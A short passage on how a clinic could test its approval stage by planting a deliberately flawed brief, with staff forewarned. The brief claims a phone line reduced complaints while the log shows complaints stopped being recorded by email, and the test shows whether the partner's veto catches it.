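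The clinic can also test the approval stage. Britain's energy department trains staff in quality assurance using a deliberately sabotaged model. The clinic could sabotage a brief in the same way, after telling staff that such tests will happen from time to time. For example, the brief might claim that a new phone line reduced complaints, while the log contains an open finding that staff stopped recording complaints by email. If the partner approves the brief, the clinic knows that the veto is not working in practice, and it can withdraw the brief before anyone spends money.
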